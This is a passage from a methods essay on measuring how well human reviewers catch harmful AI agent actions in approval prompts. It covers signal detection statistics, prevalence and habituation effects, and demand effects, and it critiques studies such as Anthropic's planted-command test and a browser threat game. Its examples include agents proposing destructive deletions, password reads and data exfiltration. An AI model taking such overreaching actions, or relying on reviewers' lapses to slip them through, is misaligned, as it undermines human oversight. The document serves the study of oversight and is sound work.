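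Pooling can therefore make a group look less capable than anyone in it. If people with the conventional prompt varied more among themselves in general caution than people with the Ledger did, pooling alone could have produced part of the apparent gain. Readers can't check this from the published averages.

Combining data from people of different ability causes a subtler distortion. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, a study of how people judge logical arguments, gives an example in which one person discriminates much better than another. Each person's two bell curves have the same spread, but combining the data makes one curve appear 1.32 times as wide as it really is.

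The formula for d′ assumes that the curves are equally wide, which may well be untrue in approval studies. Harmful actions can range from an explicit command to erase a project to a file with the wrong rows in it, so they will probably vary more than routine actions in how much suspicion they arouse.

Suppose harmful actions arouse 1.5 standard deviations more suspicion on average than harmless ones, and their curve is 1.5 times as wide. A wary person who refuses half of the harmless actions would catch 84% of the harmful ones, for a d′ of 1.0. If the same person became more trusting and refused only 2.3% of the harmless actions, they would catch 37% of the harmful ones, and d′ would rise to 1.67 even though their ability hadn't changed. Because d′ drops in this situation as people become readier to refuse, the calculation for the Ledger would understate its advantage.

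Researchers can use ratings, but not allow-or-refuse decisions, to check whether the curves are equally wide. In *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age*, participants rated 40 emails on a four-point scale from "definitely safe" to "definitely suspicious", and the researchers counted either of the two suspicious ratings as detecting a phishing email. The same scale could supply three thresholds for how suspicious a rating must be to count as a detection. Each threshold gives a catch rate and a false refusal rate. If a researcher plots the z values of the catch rates against those of the false refusal rates, the slope of the best-fitting line estimates the width of the harmless curve divided by the width of the harmful one. A slope near 1 supports using the ordinary formula.

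The drawback is that rating an action is a different task from deciding whether to allow it, and people may think more carefully when rating than when deciding.

### People who make no mistakes

Researchers could avoid pooling by calculating d′ for each participant, but many participants will have a perfect score on one kind of action. Their d′ would have no finite value, because z(0%) and z(100%) are infinite. If every participant had the conventional prompt's false refusal rate of 8.3%, about 59% of them would refuse none of their six harmless proposals.

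The usual solution is to adjust the counts. One method adds 0.5 to the number of refusals and 1 to the number of proposals, separately for harmful and harmless actions. Someone who refuses six out of six harmful actions gets a catch rate of 6.5/7, or 93%. Stanislaw and Todorov report that this method works reasonably well, and that its supporters apply it to everyone, whether or not they have a perfect score. Another method changes only the extreme rates, replacing 0% with 0.5/*n* and 100% with (*n* − 0.5)/*n*, where *n* is the number of actions the rate is based on.

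With so few decisions, though, the adjustment largely determines the result. By the first method, a person who gets all 12 decisions right has a d′ of 2.93, while someone who gets all 120 right in a longer test has a d′ of 4.80. If the first person refuses a single harmless action by accident, their d′ falls to 2.26, a drop larger than the difference between the conventional prompt and the Ledger.

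Collecting more decisions per person helps, as does analysing all the individual decisions in one regression model. *Disentangling the Relationship between Physician and Organizational Performance* did both. Doctors decided whether to make an urgent referral in 24 cases that called for one and 24 that didn't. The researchers calculated adjusted scores for each doctor and also fitted a regression, which needed no adjustment.

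### One phone call to the airport

The choice of test actions can affect a result as much as the choice of participants. In Yan's per-action group, participants approved 96 of 238 prompts (40%) for actions outside the task. The call to the airport accounted for 30 of those approvals. Excluding that call, participants approved 66 of 204 prompts (32%).

If Yan had tested only the call and the public post about travelling, the same people would have approved 54% of the overreaching actions. If Yan had tested only the lounge pass and the public post, they would have approved 26%. Recruiting a thousand more participants would give a very precise approval rate for the actions the study used, but those actions would be no more typical of what agents do.

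If we treat the 238 decisions as independent, the 40% figure has a margin of error of about 6 points. If we instead treat the seven actions as a sample of all the unrequested things an agent might do, the margin is roughly 20 points. (Seven actions with one outlier are too few for that second figure to be more than a rough guide.)

Comparisons between groups can be more reliable than the rates themselves, because every group is shown the same odd action. The standing-rules group approved 67% of its overreach prompts, 27 points more than the per-action group. Without the airport call, the gap is 28 points, so that call doesn't explain it.

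A mixed-effects model treats both the participants and the test actions as samples from larger populations. Older methods such as analysis of variance can handle only one of them that way, usually the participants, as *Intuitive Logic Revisited* explains. A simple version for approvals is:

z(chance of refusing) = −c + d′ × *H* + person + action

Here *H* is ½ for a harmful action and −½ for a harmless one. The "person" term accounts for some people refusing more often than others, and the "action" term accounts for some actions being refused more often. For an average person and action, the equation reduces to the two formulas for d′ and c. Researchers can extend it so that discrimination also varies between people.

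To compare two prompts, researchers add a term for the prompt and another for the combination of prompt and *H*. *Metacognition for Spelling in Higher Education Students with Dyslexia* compared two groups of students this way. A difference between the groups across all words indicated a different criterion. If the difference depended on whether the word contained an error, the groups differed in discrimination. An approval study could use the same two terms to test whether a new prompt improves people's judgement or only makes them warier.

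Hossain and colleagues fit a mixed-effects model with terms for participants and scenarios, because treating all 960 decisions as independent would have overstated the precision of the results. They report the model's results separately for harmful and harmless approvals, but not as a change in discrimination.

It also helps to score each action separately. *The Application of Signal Detection Theory to Acceptability Judgments*, a paper on how people judge sentences, shows how to calculate d′ for each test item by comparing its test version with its control version. With matched pairs of actions, the same calculation would show which dangers people respond to. If they refuse to delete the shared "Old drafts" folder just as often as the private one, that item's d′ is zero, even if the average across all items is high.

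### How many people a study needs

If each person sees one planted action, the number of people a study needs is simple to work out. For a catch rate *p* and a margin of error *m*, with 95% confidence, it is:

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*)/*m*²

About 14% of Anthropic's paid testers refused the planted command. A study needs about 185 people to measure a rate near that to within 5 points, and about 385 for a rate near 50%. Five points is a wide margin for a low rate, since anyone relying on the prompt would draw quite different conclusions from 9% and 19%. Halving the margin takes four times as many people.

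A study that compares two prompts needs more people, roughly 240 for each prompt, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 14% to 24%.

Giving each person several plants reduces the number of people needed, but the reduction is smaller when each person's decisions are more alike. Dividing the total number of decisions by 1 + (*k* − 1)*r* gives the equivalent number of independent decisions, where *k* is the number of plants per person and *r* is the correlation between decisions by the same person. If *r* is 0.3, six plants each for 100 people provide about as much information as one plant each for 240 people.

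A study with one planted action per person can still estimate d′ for the group, with the usual risk from pooling, but not for an individual, because each person's catch rate is either 0% or 100%. Adding 0.5 to the refusals and 1 to the proposals changes these rates to 25% and 75%. This avoids infinite values, but the result depends more on the adjustment than on the person. A researcher also can't tell whether a group catch rate of 14% means that one person in seven would reliably catch such actions or that everyone has a one-in-seven chance each time.

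Scoring each person precisely requires many planted actions. Even with 24 harmful and 24 harmless actions, as many cases as the doctors judged, a person's d′ of about 1.8 would have a margin of error of roughly 0.8.

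## How does the share of harmful actions change the result?

People usually miss a larger share of harmful items when those items are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Half of the proposals in the Ledger study were harmful, but an agent in ordinary use may propose hundreds of harmless actions for each harmful one. The same people might therefore catch a much smaller share of harmful actions at work than they did in the study.

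### Rare targets, rare hazards and rare attacks

Much of the evidence comes from visual search, in which people look for a target in a cluttered picture. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked observers to find tools among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. Across 4,000 searches in which 1% of the pictures contained a target, observers missed 41% of the targets. In another experiment, observers missed 11% of common targets, 25% of rarer ones and 52% of very rare ones.

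Detection therefore depends on how rare each kind of target is, as well as on how rare targets are overall. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports the same pattern in data from a phone game about airport baggage. Players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Similarly, a user who often has to stop an agent's careless deletions might still miss its only attempt to send out private data.

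A larger team led by Wolfe used simulated X-rays of luggage in 2007. People missed a considerably larger share of the guns and knives when 2% of bags contained one than when 50% did, mostly because they set a higher criterion for reporting a weapon. The team tried seven remedies, including forcing people to answer more slowly and having them search in pairs. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only one helped people find more of the rare targets. That remedy was short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether each answer was right, and it also produced more false alarms.

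The effect also appears when people judge a whole situation, which is closer to reading an approval prompt than searching a picture for a gun is. In *Taking prevalence effects on the road* (Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe, 2022), licensed drivers watched dashboard camera clips, each a third of a second long, and said whether they saw a hazard. In the first experiment, 16 drivers did the task on two days, once with hazards in half of the clips and once with hazards in 4%. They missed 18.2% of hazards when hazards were common and 39.7% when they were rare. False alarms fell from 8.6% to 1.4%, and discrimination (d′) didn't change significantly.

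A second group of drivers missed 36.6% of hazards at a 10% base rate and 56.9% at 1%. Half of this group had read a warning that people often miss rare events, but the warning made no significant difference. Each driver saw only five hazards at the 1% rate, so individual scores at that rate are very rough. The average across 32 drivers is more reliable.

Judging emails is closer to approving actions than visual search is, but the results of email studies conflict. In *Hacking The Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) had people handle 300 emails in a simulated clerical job, with attacks making up 1%, 5% or 20% of the messages. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. In a master's thesis, *An Exploration of the Low Prevalence Effect During Phising Detection*, Wei (2023) tried to replicate this with a larger set of real emails. Wei randomly assigned people to base rates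 of 1%, 3%, 5% or 20% and found no significant difference in misses, criterion or discrimination. The effect could still exist, because people at the 1% rate see very few phishing emails, which makes their miss rates imprecise. But the evidence is too mixed to assume that the effect on approvals is as large as the effect on visual search.

Sawyer and Hancock describe a "prevalence paradox", in which software that removes most attacks makes people more likely to miss the rest. For agents, a filter that blocks most harmful actions makes harm rarer among the prompts people see, but one that automatically approves routine actions makes harm more common. In Yan's screened group, the language model raised the share of overreach from 7 of 18 actions to 7 of the 10 that people reviewed.

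*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest summary, a meta-analysis of 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. When targets were rare, the criterion was higher by 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.1). Discrimination didn't differ reliably. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies reported larger effects than big ones, a common sign that studies with weak results went unpublished. The researchers also lacked usable data for more than half of the comparisons that qualified.

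### What people learn from feedback

In some tasks, people become more willing to report a target when targets are rare, which is the opposite of the usual effect. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) tested whether feedback explains the difference. They analysed the answers of 51 people who judged whether dots on a scale from purple to blue were blue. The share of blue dots dropped without warning from 50% to 10% after the first 200 of 600 dots. Each person did the task twice, once being told after every answer whether it was right and once without feedback.

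After blue dots became rarer, people were less likely to call a given shade blue if they got feedback, and more likely to if they didn't. Their ability to tell the colors apart hardly changed. A second experiment, with rounded and bumpy shapes, gave similar results, except that people who started with feedback kept their stricter standard after it stopped.

Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice that they keep saying "not blue", suspect that they have become too strict, and relax their standard. People with feedback can see that most of their mistakes are false alarms, so they become stricter.

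The road experiments also varied feedback, and the prevalence effect shrank or disappeared when people got less of it.

| Feedback on individual answers | Hazards missed at a 50% base rate | Hazards missed at a 4% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| After every answer | 18.2% | 39.7% |
| Only after a missed hazard | 16.1% | 25.6% |
| None | 23.6% | 26.6% |

In the meta-analysis, studies that gave feedback after every answer also found larger criterion shifts, though the confidence interval for the difference was wide.

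When people approve an agent's harmless action, the work continues. If they refuse one, the agent may stop or explain why it needed the action, so they quickly find out that refusing was a mistake, but they may not learn for weeks, if at all, that an action they approved was harmful. This would teach them to refuse less, perhaps more strongly than experiments that give equal feedback on both kinds of mistake, but none of these studies tested it. A study that gives no feedback after each decision could therefore understate how much the rarity of harmful actions matters in everyday use.

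### Expecting no harm, losing attention and clicking from habit

Rarity is one of several reasons a person might catch fewer harmful actions after a long run of harmless ones. They may read each prompt properly but need more evidence before they refuse, because they expect the action to be harmless. Their attention may fade as the session goes on. Or they may have seen so many similar prompts that they press Allow out of habit, which psychologists call habituation.

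A user's expectations depend mostly on the share of actions that seem harmful, their attention depends mostly on how long they have been working, and their habituation depends mostly on how many similar prompts they have seen. A user could become habituated even if one prompt in five were harmful, as long as nothing ever drew attention to the harm.

Evidence of habituation to agents' prompts is still limited. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) reports that 3 of 16 agent users said they read the prompts carefully, while 13 said they used "Always Allow" to get rid of them. The paper proposes an alternative to those prompts, its participants came from departmental mailing lists and LinkedIn, and their habits were self-reported rather than measured.

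False refusals can help researchers tell whether a person has raised their criterion or is skipping prompts. Suppose a person at first catches 76% of harmful actions and refuses 14% of harmless ones, as the Ledger group did, but later catches only 38%. If they still read every prompt but have raised their criterion, they will refuse about 2% of harmless actions under the standard model. If they instead approve half of the prompts without reading them and judge the rest as before, both rates halve, so they will refuse about 7%. In the second case, their measured d′ would fall from 1.8 to about 1.2, although they understand the prompts they read as well as before.

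This test can't separate fading attention from habituation, because both lead people to skip prompts. Tired people may also raise their criterion, as the factory inspectors in the previous section seem to have done. People who expect no harm may also decide to read less. In visual search, people give up sooner when targets are rare, so the effects of expectation and attention partly overlap.

### The best criterion when harm is rare

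A person who seldom meets a harmful action should be less willing to refuse actions. Kosovicheva and colleagues note in their summary of decision theory that the size of this shift depends on the base rate of harmful actions and on how serious each kind of mistake is.

The calculation uses a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often harmful actions arouse a given level of suspicion than harmless ones do. If the action is harmful, refusing it gains the value of a catch and avoids the cost of a miss. If the action is harmless, refusing it gives up the value of a correct approval and adds the cost of a false refusal. With a base rate of *p*, the expected gain and loss are equal when:

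likelihood ratio = (1 − *p*)/*p* × (value of a correct approval + cost of a false refusal)/(value of a catch + cost of a miss)

An ideal reviewer refuses any action whose likelihood ratio is above this value. If half of all actions are harmful and the stakes are equal (the two sums in brackets are the same), the value is 1, so the reviewer should refuse any action that seems more typical of harmful actions than of harmless ones. If 1% of actions are harmful and the stakes are still equal, the value is 99.

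If the two bell curves of suspicion are equally wide, the best criterion (c) is the natural logarithm of this value divided by d′. For the Ledger group's d′ of 1.77 and a base rate of 1%, that is 4.60/1.77, or about 2.6. The harmful curve peaks only 0.885 standard deviations above the midpoint between the curves, so the threshold is about 1.7 standard deviations beyond that peak. The ideal reviewer would therefore catch only about 4% of harmful actions and refuse roughly one harmless action in 4,000.

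People with the Ledger caught 76% of harmful actions when half of all actions were harmful. If only 1% were harmful, someone equally able to tell harmful actions from harmless ones could catch 4% and still be making the best possible decisions for those stakes. A low catch rate therefore doesn't by itself prove poor comprehension.

Equal stakes are unrealistic for many actions, though. Stopping an agent from deleting an empty folder wastes a few seconds, while letting it delete five colleagues' files may waste days. The table shows the ideal reviewer's catch rate, again with a d′ of 1.77, when a decision about a harmful action matters 1, 10 or 100 times as much as one about a harmless action.

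| Base rate | Equal stakes | Harm matters 10 times as much | Harm matters 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 81% | 99% | More than 99% |
| 10% | 36% | 83% | 99% |
| 1% | 4% | 34% | 81% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 4% | 34% |

High stakes can cancel out a low base rate, but they also lead to more false refusals. To catch 81% of harmful actions at a base rate of 1%, this reviewer would have to refuse 19% of harmless actions, which few users would tolerate for long.

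People adjust c in the right direction, but not by exactly the amount the formula gives. In the first road experiment, the best c with equal stakes would have been 0 when half of the clips had a hazard and about 1.3 when 4% did. Drivers' values were 0.24 and 0.99. Stakes also matter, at least in visual search. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that people found rare targets faster and more accurately when some targets earned larger rewards than others, but that frequency had a stronger effect than reward.

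By this formula, a reviewer should still catch most obvious dangers when harmful actions are rare. If anyone who reads an action can tell that it's destructive and not routine, d′ will be high. With a d′ of 4, the ideal reviewer would catch 80% of harmful actions even at a base rate of 1%, if missing a harmful action and blocking a safe one were equally bad. When people approve such obviously destructive actions, it's more likely that they didn't read them, or didn't think the damage would be real, than that they weighed the evidence and judged it too weak.

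### When most refusals are mistakes

The share of harmful actions also affects how likely a refused action is to be harmful. Suppose that people with the Ledger refused 75.8% of harmful actions and 14.2% of harmless ones whatever that share was. Among 1,000 proposals, half of them harmful, they would refuse 379 harmful actions and 71 harmless ones, so 84% of refused actions would be harmful. If only ten of the 1,000 were harmful, they would refuse about eight harmful actions and 141 harmless ones, so only 5% of refused actions would be harmful.

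Someone in the second situation would make about 18 unnecessary refusals for each harmful action they stopped. They would probably start to refuse less often, and each decision to do so would seem sensible because nearly every recent refusal had been a mistake. So it isn't safe to assume that the catch rate and false refusal rate from a study where harm is common will both hold in everyday use.

Researchers who plan to use refusals as a warning signal face the same problem. In the Ledger study, a company that investigated every refusal would have found a real violation most of the time. If 1% of the proposed actions were harmful, most of its investigations would find harmless emails and purchases.

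### One dangerous command among many

Anthropic's study of 1,053 paid testers, published in August 2026, comes closer to a realistic share of harmful actions than most approval experiments do. Each tester saw one dangerous command, which is 2% of the prompts in a 50-prompt session. The command was refused by 13.6% of testers, with a margin of error of about 2 points.

Testers who met the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who met it after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic presents this as people doing worse as sessions get longer. That may well be true, and we would expect it from the prevalence effect, fading attention and habituation. But Anthropic doesn't say in the announcement whether it randomized how many prompts each tester saw before the dangerous one.

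Without random assignment, the fall could come from differences between testers. Suppose careful testers refuse the command 20% of the time and hasty ones 3% of the time, however long they have been working. If 80% of the testers who meet the command early are careful, that group will refuse it about 17% of the time. Hasty testers get through prompts faster, so they might make up most of the testers who had already seen 50. If only 12% of this later group are careful, it will refuse the command about 5% of the time, although nobody has become less careful. Longer sessions might also have involved different coding tasks.

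Testers who saw the command late had seen more harmless prompts, worked longer and clicked Allow more often. Even if the number of prompts was random, the result wouldn't show which of these caused it.

The announcement doesn't report how often testers refused harmless commands either, so nobody can calculate how well they told harmful commands from harmless ones (d′). Their d′ would be about 0.8 if they refused 3% of harmless commands and about 2.0 if they refused 0.1%. The second figure is higher than the d′ of people with the Ledger. Since Anthropic describes the planted command as "clearly dangerous", a d′ of 0.8 would suggest that many testers weren't really reading the commands.

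Anthropic had an interest in the result, which it used to support making auto mode, its automated check, the default for several Claude Code plans. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%), including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers refused only six that it allowed. This difference is hard to dismiss, but the comparison leaves out auto mode's false refusal rate.

These points don't make the 13.6% figure wrong. It comes from a large study that used a simple measure and gave each person only one planted dangerous command. The evidence for a decline within sessions is weaker, and an independent team would need to repeat the study with the position of the dangerous command assigned at random.

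### A game in which a third of the commands are threats

A browser game produced a very different result. Players approved or denied a coding agent's commands against the clock, and about 34% of the commands were threats. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports that, across more than 40,000 plays, the average player missed a third of the threats. It bases this on a mean accuracy of 66.3% but doesn't make clear whether that figure covers only the threats.

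Players also blocked many harmless commands. They blocked a routine command to clear out old build files 45% of the time, perhaps because it deletes things. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. The 409,000 decisions averaged only about ten per play, of which three or four were on threats, so catching every threat was much easier than it would be in a long session.

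How often players missed a harmful command depended heavily on the kind of threat, even though the base rate was the same. Players missed 12% of obviously destructive commands, such as one that erases a whole disk, but 35% of commands that went beyond the task, such as one that reads stored passwords. They did worst on a command that runs a script saved in the project under a harmless name, approving it 65% of the time. The agent's history, just above the prompt, showed that the script would send data to an outside server.

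The closest match to Anthropic's planted command is the obviously destructive group. Players caught 88% of those, compared with 13.6% for Anthropic's testers. The share of harmful actions may not explain this gap, because the two studies differ in almost every other way too.

| | Anthropic's study | Browser game |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful commands | One per session | About 34% of commands |
| Who took part | Paid testers | Anyone who chose to play, including readers of a technology forum |
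| Main task | Coding | Deciding on commands |
| What people expected | They didn't know which behaviour was under test | They knew they were looking for threats |
| Feedback after a mistake | None described | The game froze for a couple of seconds |
| Time limit | None described | A running clock |

The players had chosen to spend their free time spotting dangerous commands, and some may have played several times and remembered the threats. The clock probably made them less accurate. Feedback could have raised or lowered their accuracy, since it would help them learn the threats but also teach them how common threats were.

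We can use the road experiments to guess roughly how much of the gap the base rate could explain. Going from 34% to 2% cuts the odds that an action is harmful by a factor of about 25, almost the same as going from 50% to 4%, which raised the drivers' criterion by 0.75. If players' criterion rose by the same amount and their discrimination didn't change, their catch rate for destructive commands would fall from 88% to about 67%, still far above 13.6%. The true figure for commands could be quite different, but much of the gap seems likely to come from something other than the base rate, such as knowing what to look for.

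scalex.dev also found that players' miss rates fell over the first few commands and then rose towards the end of each play. This looks like the decline that Anthropic reported, but these plays were short, and players may simply have rushed to fit in a few more commands before time ran out.

### Designs that isolate the base rate

The most direct way to measure the effect of the base rate is to randomly assign people to different rates and keep everything else the same. One reason researchers often make half of the actions harmful is that lower rates require many more prompts. To collect 600 decisions on harmful actions, a study needs 1,200 prompts at a base rate of 50% and 60,000 at 1%. If each decision takes 33 seconds, as it typically did with the Ledger, participants would spend a total of about 11 hours at the 50% rate and about 550 hours at the 1% rate.

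A cheaper design compares everyone on a single action. Each participant sees 100 prompts. In the last, which is the same for everyone, the agent proposes to delete the shared "Old drafts" folder. Among the first 99, one group sees no harmful actions, another sees two and a third sees 50. Since all three groups have seen the same number of prompts, if the third refuses the final deletion far more often than the first, the earlier harmful actions must have caused the difference. Three more groups would see the same first 99 prompts as these groups, followed by a harmless version of the last prompt in which only the user can open the folder. Comparing refusals across all six groups would show whether people had become better at recognising harm or just more likely to refuse.

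This design still doesn't separate the share of harmful actions from their number, because people who have seen 50 harmful actions have also had more practice. Kosovicheva and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing the rare-hazard session with only the first 40 clips of the common-hazard session, so that drivers had seen about 20 hazards in each. Drivers still missed about twice as many when hazards were rare. An approval study could instead give everyone the same practice with harmful actions beforehand and tell them that the practice doesn't reflect how common harm will be later.

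To study long sessions, researchers can choose at random, before each session starts, whether the dangerous prompt will come fifth, 25th or 75th. They should count everyone they assigned, including people who give up before reaching the dangerous prompt, since those who last until the 75th may be unusually patient or unusually hasty. Varying the position would show whether people get worse at catching the dangerous prompt, but not why. To find out why, researchers could give some participants a ten-minute break just before the dangerous prompt and show it to others in a new layout. If the break restores the catch rate, fading attention is a likely cause. If only the new layout does, habituation is more likely, though any surprising change may also make people suspicious. Giving some participants a break or a new layout before a harmless prompt would show whether it does.

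Studies also need to vary the feedback participants receive. One group could get no feedback, and another could be told immediately after each decision whether it was right. A third could get the feedback of ordinary use, in which unnecessary refusals cause visible delays but approvals of harmful actions go unnoticed. Testing all three groups at both a high and a low base rate of harmful actions would show whether the usual laboratory practice of giving no feedback hides a prevalence effect, as it did for drivers.

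Planted actions can give people feedback. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* found that people missed fewer rare targets when researchers scattered known targets through the task and told people afterwards whether they had found them. The benefit was largely limited to the kind of target researchers had planted. A company could use planted prompts to keep its staff alert, but someone who has just learned that they approved a fake deletion may watch for deletions and still let the agent send out the invoice file.

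## What changes when participants know they are being tested?

Participants who know a study is about spotting harm tend to spot more of it. They read each prompt looking for a trap, which few people do when an agent is tidying their files at work. This may partly explain why players of the browser game, who knew they were looking for threats, caught many more destructive commands than Anthropic's testers did. But knowing about the test can also make people careless, because they may trust the researchers not to let anything bad happen.

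### Four things a participant may know

A study participant who approves an agent's actions may know that researchers are recording their decisions, that the study is about security, that some of the actions are harmful, or what result the researchers hope for. Knowing any of these things can raise or lower the catch rate.

| What the participant knows | Why they might catch more | Why they might catch less |
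|---|---|---|
| Researchers are recording their decisions | Somebody will see their mistakes | They assume that the researchers have made everything safe |
| The study is about security | They think of risks that wouldn't otherwise occur to them | They assume that any danger is staged |
| Some actions are harmful, and their job is to find them | They inspect every prompt | They look only for the kind of harm the instructions describe |
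| The researchers expect a new prompt to work better | They try harder with the new prompt | They rely on the new prompt to point out any danger |

Almost every participant knows that researchers are recording something, because the consent form mentions it. Participants can also work out what is being tested, even when researchers try to hide it. Li and colleagues kept their attacks secret, but before the tasks they asked people how much they trusted AI systems, how often they double-checked the output and how confident they were of spotting problems. Those questions could easily have made some participants more alert to problems.

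### What volunteers will do for an experimenter

Orne (1962) argued in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* that volunteers try to work out what the researchers want to show and then, often without realising it, behave in a way that supports it. He called the cues they use *demand characteristics*, which include the advertisement, rumours about the study, the room and the procedure itself. The resulting change in behaviour is a demand effect. If a participant approves ten actions with a plain prompt and ten more with an elaborate one that lists consequences, they can guess which prompt the researchers designed.

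Orne also found that volunteers would do almost anything an experimenter asked. Some acquaintances agreed to do a favour, and others agreed to take part in an experiment. When asked to do five push-ups, the first group asked "Why?" and the second asked "Where?" In another test, volunteers received about 2,000 sheets of random digits, each requiring 224 additions, and were still working when the experimenter gave up after five and a half hours. Orne's team then told volunteers to tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces before starting another, and they still tended to carry on for hours. Afterwards, they said the task must have been a test of endurance or something similar.

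These informal trials had three or four people per group, but they suggest two opposite problems for approval studies. A volunteer this diligent may read 50 prompts more carefully than they would at their own desk. But a volunteer who assumes that every strange request has a good purpose may let an agent delete a folder because the study seems to call for it.

Orne's team ran a more careful test of demand effects, using the trappings of sensory deprivation research without cutting anyone off from sights or sounds. Volunteers spent four hours in a well-lit room with comfortable chairs, ice water and a sandwich. The experimenters gave one group a red panic button. They gave the other group, of ten people, no button and told them they were only control subjects. The groups differed in the predicted direction on 13 of 14 measures. Only six of those differences were significant, even at a lenient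 10% level, but a combined test gave a probability of 0.001 that chance alone would produce such a result. The trappings evidently caused some of the effects that researchers had been attributing to deprivation. A long consent form about AI risks might similarly affect how people respond to an approval prompt.

Demand effects don't always favour the researchers' hypothesis. Orne suspected that cues influence volunteers most when they convey a study's purpose without making it obvious. Volunteers who fully know what the researchers expect may overcorrect in an effort to be honest.

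### Telling half the participants

Researchers can measure the effect of knowing a study's subject by telling only some of the participants. In *Phishing for the Truth*, Parsons, McCormac and colleagues (2013) asked 117 people to manage 50 emails in a role-play exercise. Half knew that the study was assessing how well they could identify phishing emails. This group handled the phishing emails significantly better and took longer to decide.

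The informed participants had become better at telling phishing from genuine emails, not just more willing to call an email phishing. Researchers therefore can't avoid the problem by reporting discrimination (d′) instead of the catch rate. If participants in an approval study are told what it is testing, they may reach a higher d′ than they would in ordinary use.

A second paper on the same 117 people, *The design of phishing studies*, concludes that priming participants in this way limits how far phishing results generalise. *Why do some people manage phishing e‐mails better than others?*, by Pattinson, Jerram and colleagues, also reports that informed participants managed phishing emails better. But the two teams share many members, so this isn't independent confirmation. Their participants were university students, and they don't claim to have measured how susceptible people really are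 to phishing.

The uninformed participants in these experiments still knew they were in a study, so the comparison measures the effect of knowing what the study was about, not the effect of being observed. Everyday performance could be worse than the uninformed group's if being observed made participants more careful. It could be better if they took less care with somebody else's emails than they would with their own.

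An approval study could easily copy this design. A random half of participants would read "This study tests whether people notice harmful actions", and the other half would read only about the task. Within each half, some people would see the shared "Old drafts" folder and others would see the private one. If the sentence raised refusals from 20% to 40% for the shared folder but only from 10% to 12% for the private one, it would mostly have made people notice the danger. Similar increases for both folders would mean it had mostly made people wary of deletions. Either way, the researchers would know how much their other results depend on what they told participants.

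### "They wouldn't let me do harm"

Trust in the researchers can have the opposite effect. *On the challenges in usable security lab studies* (Sotirakopoulos et al., 2011) replicated an earlier study of SSL warnings, which browsers show when they can't establish a verified secure connection to a website. *The Lab Study Troubles* (2011), by LERSSE, the computer security group behind the replication, reports that participants' behavior in the laboratory differed strongly from what they said they would do in similar everyday situations. The group attributed the difference to the laboratory and the security it offered.

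A participant who sees a warning on a university's computer, during a task that a researcher has set, has good reason to think that continuing is safe. Likewise, when an agent asks to delete a folder, a participant may understand exactly what deletion does and still approve it, assuming that the researchers have kept a copy.

The evidence is weaker than it may seem, though, because participants only said how they would behave in everyday life. Someone who has just clicked through a warning in front of a researcher may want to sound more careful than they are. The team had also changed the original study's design, and web technology had changed since then, so a difference between the two studies' results wouldn't show how the laboratory affected people.

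Even participants who have something to lose may trust the researchers to protect it. For example, someone who lets an agent work on their own photographs may believe that the researchers would stop it from erasing them. To find out, researchers have to ask participants what they thought would happen to the files and whether they thought anyone would step in.

### Hiding the measured behaviour

To keep participants from focusing on the test, researchers usually give them a real task and a cover story. They might hire people to organise a shared drive with an agent's help, without mentioning that they will count refusals. Participants then see the request to delete "Old drafts" as one prompt among dozens. Felt and colleagues did something similar when they asked Android users to find and install a coupon app before questioning them about permissions.

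A real task is better than an elaborate false one because it requires fewer lies and gives people a reason to pay attention to something other than the prompts. But a cover story only changes what participants guess the researchers want, so demand effects remain. People hired to organise a drive will probably guess that the researchers want it organised, and pressing Allow helps to get that done. Participants may also disbelieve the story. Orne found that students expected deception so often that they distrusted even honest psychologists.

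Researchers can test whether the cover story affects the results by using two different ones. They could tell half the participants that the study measures how much time the agent saves, and the other half that it measures how well the finished drive is organised. If both groups refuse the deletion equally often, the exact story probably doesn't matter much. If the first group refuses far less often, part of the result comes from people trying to be fast.

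When a study compares prompts, participants should also see only one version and shouldn't learn that there is another. The staff who run sessions or mark explanations shouldn't know which version a participant saw. In hypnosis studies by Orne's team, the experimenter who ran the session likewise didn't know which volunteers were hypnotised and which were only pretending. The pretenders fooled even well-trained hypnotists, so convincing behaviour didn't show that hypnosis had caused it.

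### Finding out what participants suspected

Researchers can ask participants afterwards whether they believed the cover story, but those who saw through it are likely to politely hide this if asked bluntly. Orne describes a "pact of ignorance", in which the participant doesn't want to spoil the study and the experimenter, who needs the data, doesn't want to know. He recommends starting with a very general question and leaving specific ones until much later. If participants say "I don't know", he recommends encouraging them to guess, because most turn out to have a definite idea.

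For an approval study, the sequence might be:

1. "What do you think this study was about?"
2. "Did anything affect how you responded to the agent's requests?"
3. "Did any of the requests seem out of place? Which ones?"
4. "Did you think that we had put any of them there on purpose? When did you first think so?"

When researchers ask participants what they suspected, the first answer is the most useful. By the fourth question, the researchers have revealed what they were testing, and a participant who suspected nothing may claim to have had doubts all along. Each answer should therefore go on a separate page that the participant can't change later. Someone who doesn't know what the participant did in the study should then judge how accurately the participant guessed its purpose.

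Excluding participants who guessed they were being tested can introduce a new bias, because catching a harmful action is itself a good reason to suspect a test. Suppose 40 of 200 participants refuse the planted deletion, a catch rate of 20%. Afterwards, 20 of those 40 say they suspected a test, compared with 16 of the other 160. Excluding all 36 would leave 20 catches among 164 people, or 12%. The 20% figure is right if people became suspicious because they had caught the deletion, but 12% may be closer if they were already suspicious. It makes sense to report both figures, along with when participants say they became suspicious.

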